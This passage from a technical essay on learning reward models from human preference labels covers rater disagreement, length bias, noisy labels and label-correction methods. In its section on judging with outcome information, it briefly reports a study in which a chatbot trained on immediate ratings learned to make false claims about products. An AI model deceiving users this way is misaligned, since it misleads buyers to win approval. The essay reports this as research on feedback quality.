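One alternative is a mixture model, which assigns raters to groups and learns a separate reward for each. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores generally can't reproduce the choices of several such groups together. In the example of ten raters who use screen readers, recording the group takes 38 bits and saves far more, so a mixture model could find it. The raters in a group it finds label alike, but that could be because they share a need or because they all misread the same instruction.

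Shirali and colleagues prove a further limit on DPO and similar methods. Even when every group has labelled every pair, a training loss guaranteed to find the best policy for the average user can learn only from the pairs on which all groups agree. To use all the data, a developer has to train separate reward models and average them, which takes more computation and storage.

Another option is to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, so that

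P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides raters gets a large s. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's dialogues, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models weren't told which question a rater had answered. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The table gives the results for single scores and for the second version of the method.

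| Score | Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single | Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Average of the range | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Bottom 1 per cent of the range | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Using the bottom of the range penalises any answer that some raters would score very low. This nearly halved the failures of the single score but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. It suits safety, where a developer may want one group's objection to work almost as a veto. But if raters were judging the length of a summary, the same rule would favour whatever length nobody strongly dislikes.

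However, a wide range alone doesn't show what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random misjudgement as a kind of hidden context too, so careless labels and divided values can both increase s.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that output distributions, using every rater's label instead of the majority's. These models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones; their AUC was 0.16 higher. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people estimate, for each of 150 pairs, how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several. Adding simulated disagreement from a language model to the training raised the second correlation to 0.63. The estimates are guesses about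 other people, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.57 is in the direction the theory predicts.

### Asking the same person again

Asking a rater the same questions twice can show how much of their disagreement comes from slips. The formula for two raters who share a standard also works for one rater asked twice, so random slips on a share ε of comparisons make the two answers differ at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε). Suppose a rater contradicts the general rule on 25 per cent of comparisons but contradicts their own earlier answers on only 10 per cent of repeats. Then ε is about 5 per cent, and the rater's settled view must depart from the rule on about 22 per cent of comparisons, so most of the disagreement is a consistent difference rather than error.

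Raters are often less steady than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants reversed or dropped about a third of their choices within three days. People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the answers swapped. No repeated rating changed by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality because raters don't have to decide what they want.

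Changes of wording can also reveal unstable judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. This evidence comes from only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

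Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch a rater who answers at random but not to measure ε well. With 20 repeats and a true reversal rate of 10 per cent, the standard error of the estimated rate is nearly 7 percentage points.

A rater's consistency is limited evidence that their disagreement reflects different values. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Their disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions and may not reflect different values. Mistakes can also be stable for a while. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort labels. If a tired rater starts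 choosing the shorter answer, a repeat an hour later may give the same result. The time of each label is then hidden context, and recording it would let a short clause describe the pattern.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose the prompts to provoke disagreement, and nearly two thirds came from the middle of the range between benign and harmful.

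Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so "inconsistent" here refers to how a rater's ratings vary across similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random groups of that rater's ratings. A low ratio means that the rater gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. They split the raters at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

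Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11 per cent, and draws from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure seems to add them. But the claim is about removing the inconsistent half, which flipped only the 17. The natural baseline would be removing a random half of the raters, which might also flip some verdicts on prompts this contested.

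The reported 13-point shift in the average rating needs a similar correction. It is the difference between the two halves' averages, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

The more consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements. But a careful rater could also score as inconsistent. Someone who rates a security researcher's question about hacking at 10 and an attacker's at 90 will have a high variance within that theme, while someone who rates everything about hacking at 80 will have none. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore remove people who judge requests by their details, which would make the labels stricter.

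Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict inconsistency from raters' demographic or psychological traits, so developers can't screen for it in advance. Traits did weakly predict the harm ratings themselves. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and that more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Together the traits explained about 2 per cent of the variance, or 7 per cent with their interactions, so most of the disagreement has other causes. Safety models still predicted individual ratings significantly better when researchers adapted them to each person. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

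### Should developers remove dissenters?

Removing a dissenting rater's labels is most justified when the question has a right answer and the rater has a poor record on questions with known answers. Labels from someone who clicks at random are noise and don't represent anyone's values. Removal also makes sense when raters only stand in for the developers. Coyne cites the InstructGPT team, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

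In 2022, Anthropic's researchers banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter on agreement, because they expected diverse judgements to be valuable. Coyne argues that developers shouldn't use agreement between raters to test quality at all if the raters are supposed to show what the public thinks or decide on its behalf. A developer who removes dissenters and then says the remaining raters speak for the public misrepresents who made the decision.

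Dissenters can also be right about facts. Coyne notes that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. The blind rater knows better than the other 66 whether an answer works with a screen reader, and filtering by agreement would remove the only rater with that expertise.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a procedure for each. For example, a developer could remove raters who often get arithmetic wrong but still count every vote on how much detail an answer should give.

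## What evidence beyond the labels can show that a pattern is a mistake?

The rule includes a 20-bit clause about length because raters chose the longer answer in 65 of the 100 comparisons where it was less useful. More labels of the same kind would only strengthen the case for the clause. To find out whether the raters were making a mistake, a developer has to change the answers, the questions, the judging conditions or the raters. Behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, so each kind of evidence also needs an assumption about which judgements to trust.

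### Pairs that differ only in length

A longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too. It may contain more facts or have a kinder tone, and ordinary labels don't show which difference the raters liked. In a controlled pair, both answers have the same content, but one is padded. If raters choose the padded answer half the time, they were never responding to length itself, and the clause about length reflected something else that tends to come with longer answers. If they choose it 65 times in 100, length itself affects their choices.

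Language models can write such pairs, but they tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have no effect on a reward model's score. But when GPT-4o rewrote one review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score. When GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, because both rewrites had clean spelling. Across the whole set, comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero, however many typos the originals contained. The same method greatly reduced the apparent effect of length on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from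 comparing answers that also differ in other ways.

The unwanted changes cancel only if they are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. A language model tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used this method for their controlled pairs in 2025, illustrate padding with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The 41-word version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, advice a reader might reasonably want. Even swapping a pronoun can change other words. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), using "they" changed "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs, and one reward model favoured "they" over the female pronoun more often in those pairs.

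The judging conditions can also differ from those of ordinary labelling. The people who judged jargon for Bharadwaj and colleagues had to write a reason for each choice and could judge at most three pairs. Having to give reasons may partly explain why they liked jargon less than the training labels suggested.

A well-made controlled pair shows that length affects choices. Calling that effect a mistake also assumes that length has no value once the content is fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar assumption when they retrained their reward models. They had GPT-4o add a feature such as length to answers that raters had already rejected, then labeled the original winner as better than the altered answer without collecting new ratings.

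### Questions with known answers

For arithmetic, the assumption is easier to accept, because a correct sum is better than a wrong one however long the answer is. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined people's choices between answers to maths questions. In 23 per cent of cases, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and people chose the correct one in 74 per cent of those cases. The noise rate η is therefore 26 per cent, measured against facts instead of another rater's opinion. However, AI models decided which answers were correct, and they may have made some of the errors.

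Known answers can also expose a length bias. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the model was (medians of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5). Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Participants were asked to estimate accuracy, so their extra confidence was a mistake by the standard they were given. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, and the effect might be smaller in people who can check an explanation.

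A developer can turn such errors into a model of the rater. Suppose people mark single answers as correct or incorrect, accepting a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. If θ is the true share of correct answers, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that

θ = (share accepted − b) / (a − b).

For example, if people accept 90 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of wrong ones and 66 per cent overall, then 60 per cent of the answers are correct. This estimate depends on accurate error rates. If people actually accept half of the wrong answers on this topic, then only 40 per cent of the answers are correct.

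The same problem arises when we use the length bias measured on sums to correct ratings of advice. Suppose raters choose the correct sum 80 per cent of the time when both answers are equally long, and 60 per cent when the wrong one is twice as long. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra length is then worth 0.98 points. In the running example, the longer answer wins 65 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.62 points. Subtracting 0.98 puts it 0.36 behind, so unbiased raters would choose it only 41 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that length influences raters equally on both kinds of question. Someone who can't check a sum may fall back on length, but may not need to when reading advice about necklaces.

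Known answers also help to sort errors by cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by difficult items, lasting differences between people, and passing lapses such as tiredness. A bias that nearly everyone shares, such as a preference for long answers, would look like item difficulty, so the developer would still have to notice that the difficult items are the ones with long wrong answers.

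Experts can only partly check the answers to many questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer and tended to score lower on safety-related criteria. Using those scores to correct the preferences assumes that the people who wrote the criteria weighted safety correctly against clarity and other qualities.

### Judging again with more time or help

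Without an answer key, a developer can ask people to judge again under better conditions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing language models, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and choose by length or formatting. If a preference for longer answers disappears when people read carefully, haste is a likely cause.

Extra time may not be enough to make people's judgments accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a correlation of only 0.10 between the time people spent and their accuracy, although people may have spent longer on harder claims, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time.

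Information about the outcome can change a judgement much more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each person questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Feedback used to train the chatbot | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regret rate (%) |
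|---|---|---|---|
| Given right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64 |
| Given after seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23 |

The first ratings were nearly the same for the two chatbots, although one had learned to make false claims about the products. An AI judge supplied the training feedback for both, so people only tested the trained chatbots. The second ratings deserve more weight here because participants had a definite requirement and found out whether they had met it. Hindsight is less reliable when luck affects the outcome. For example, a patient who took a sensible risk and did badly may rate good medical advice poorly.

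Help from an AI model can make judgements better or worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. They tested assistance mainly on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Individual raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent when they saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found. The advantage disappeared when raters also saw its reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71 to 86 per cent, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without help.

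In a later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy. By then, practised raters working alone were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1 per cent.

AI assistance can also lead many people to make the same mistake. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) agreed with a language model's wrong answers 78 per cent of the time, on questions selected because most people get them wrong. Labels collected with such help would agree closely, and a developer might wrongly take the agreement as a sign of careful thought. Jain and colleagues could detect over-reliance because they had reference labels from high-quality raters. A developer without such labels has to assume the assisted verdict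 is better.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few careful ones

Experts are expensive, so a developer may have 500 expert labels and 10,000 cheap ones. If the developer simply pooled them, the cheap labels would largely determine the result. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the expert labels to estimate how far off the cheap ones are.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the longer answer is better. The cheap labels favour it in 60 per cent of the 10,000 comparisons. Another 500 comparisons have both cheap and expert labels. On these, the cheap labels favour the longer answer 61 per cent of the time and the expert labels 48 per cent. The cheap labels are 13 points too high, so subtracting 13 from the original 60 gives a corrected estimate of 47 per cent.

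The cheap labels help more when they match the experts' on more individual comparisons. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points with the expert labels alone. The correction lowers it to 1.7 points if the cheap and expert labels disagree on 15 per cent of comparisons, but hardly changes it if they disagree on 25 per cent. At 32 per cent, the standard error rises to 2.5 points. That much disagreement is realistic, since an AI judge's labels in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) matched ordinary voters' on only 68 per cent of comparisons. Giving the cheap labels less weight avoids this increase, but no number of them can remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 expert labels.

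Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in exchange for less random variation. With plenty of cheap labels, the best weight on the correction from n trusted labels is about

w = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias that the cheap labels introduce into a training step, and S is the random variation in the trusted labels' effect that the cheap labels don't account for. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight is 0.33 with 50 trusted labels and 0.91 with 1,000.

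They tested the method by training the last layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 comparisons. They kept the original labels for 5 per cent of the training data and replaced the rest with labels from smaller reward models. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with original labels (%) | Trusted labels only (%) | Simple pooling (%) | Unbiased correction (%) | *ABC-Align* (%) |
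|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Both corrections beat simple pooling. In the last row, however, accuracy rose from 66 to 71 per cent even though the verdicts agreed with the original labels only at chance level, and such verdicts should contain almost no information about preferences. At least part of the gain probably came from something else, such as more stable training or chance variation between runs.

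The trusted labels in this experiment were the dataset's own, and no expert had checked them. They come from the same collection in which Bharadwaj and colleagues found a slight preference for jargon. The method would shift cheap labels towards that preference, because it treats the trusted labels as correct.

The trusted comparisons must also resemble the others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluating models this way assumes that earlier labels don't influence which comparisons people judge next. Developers have good reason to break this assumption. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), for example, proposes sending experts the items an AI labeller is least certain about. That finds many errors with few expert labels, but experts also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, since those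 may contain a shared bias. Random samples can be small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated AI judges' error rates from a tenth of the human votes, which was about 49 votes for one pair of models. An error rate of 30 per cent estimated from so few votes, however, has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

### Moving the length clause

Suppose the 1,000 labels in the running example came from hurried raters. The developer collects another 1,000 labels on the same mix of comparisons from raters who have plenty of time. In the 100 comparisons where the less useful answer is at least twice as long, these raters choose it only 10 times. They break the 60-bit rule in 100 of the other 900 comparisons, so the rule has 110 exceptions among the new labels. These numbers are also invented, and no published study appears to make this calculation.

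The data include whether each label was made carefully. A condition such as "if the rater was hurried" takes 10 bits to state, and the two exception counts take about 20 bits in every case.

| Where the length clause applies | Rule, clause and condition (bits) | Exceptions, hurried labels | Exceptions, careful labels | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60 | 250 | 110 | 1,381 |
| To all ratings | 80 | 220 | 190 | 1,552 |
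| To hurried ratings only | 90 | 220 | 110 | 1,360 |

With only the hurried labels, the shortest description included the clause in the rule for everyone. With careful labels added, it uses the plain rule for careful ratings and adds the clause only for hurried ones. About 50 careful labels would be enough to justify this condition, which shortens the description by roughly 0.2 bits per careful label. A developer could train the reward model with the condition (hurried or careful) as an input, then score every answer as if careful raters had judged it.

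The shortest description is only 21 bits shorter than the one without the clause, so a developer who allows that much slack could drop the clause. Dropping it would do no harm, because both descriptions give the same rule for careful ratings.

The record of labeling conditions matters more when careful labels are scarce. Suppose a file mixes 10,000 hurried labels with 1,000 careful ones without marking which are which. The longer answer then wins 660 of the 1,100 affected comparisons, and the clause favoring longer answers goes back into the rule for everyone.

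Controlled pairs can change which clause belongs in the shortest description. If raters are indifferent between padded and unpadded versions of the same content, a clause about length doesn't help predict those labels. A clause about extra detail might then give a shorter description overall, even if the clause itself takes more bits to state.

### Choosing which judgements count

The calculation links the preference for length to hurried rating, but it doesn't show that hurried raters are wrong. A program that adds the length clause when raters are hurried is the same as one that removes it when they are careful. Someone could argue that people really like long answers, and that careful raters suppress this because brevity is easier to defend. The developer has to decide whether hurried or careful ratings reveal what people value.

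Sometimes there is no obvious reason to trust one condition over the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group of 53 people rated answers as text and another 53 rated the same words as audio. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was stronger for text, with a coefficient of 4.92 against 3.52 for audio. A developer could attribute the difference to the format. The part of the effect common to both groups could be a value or a bias, but the shortest description would put it in the general rule either way, because it appears in both.

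The same would happen in the running example if the careful raters also chose the longer answer 65 times in 100. The clause would save about 75 bits on their labels, and the condition would save none. Another test, such as asking people again after they have used the advice, might still separate length from usefulness. If the preference persists under every condition the developer tries, it stays in the value rule, even if it is a mistake.
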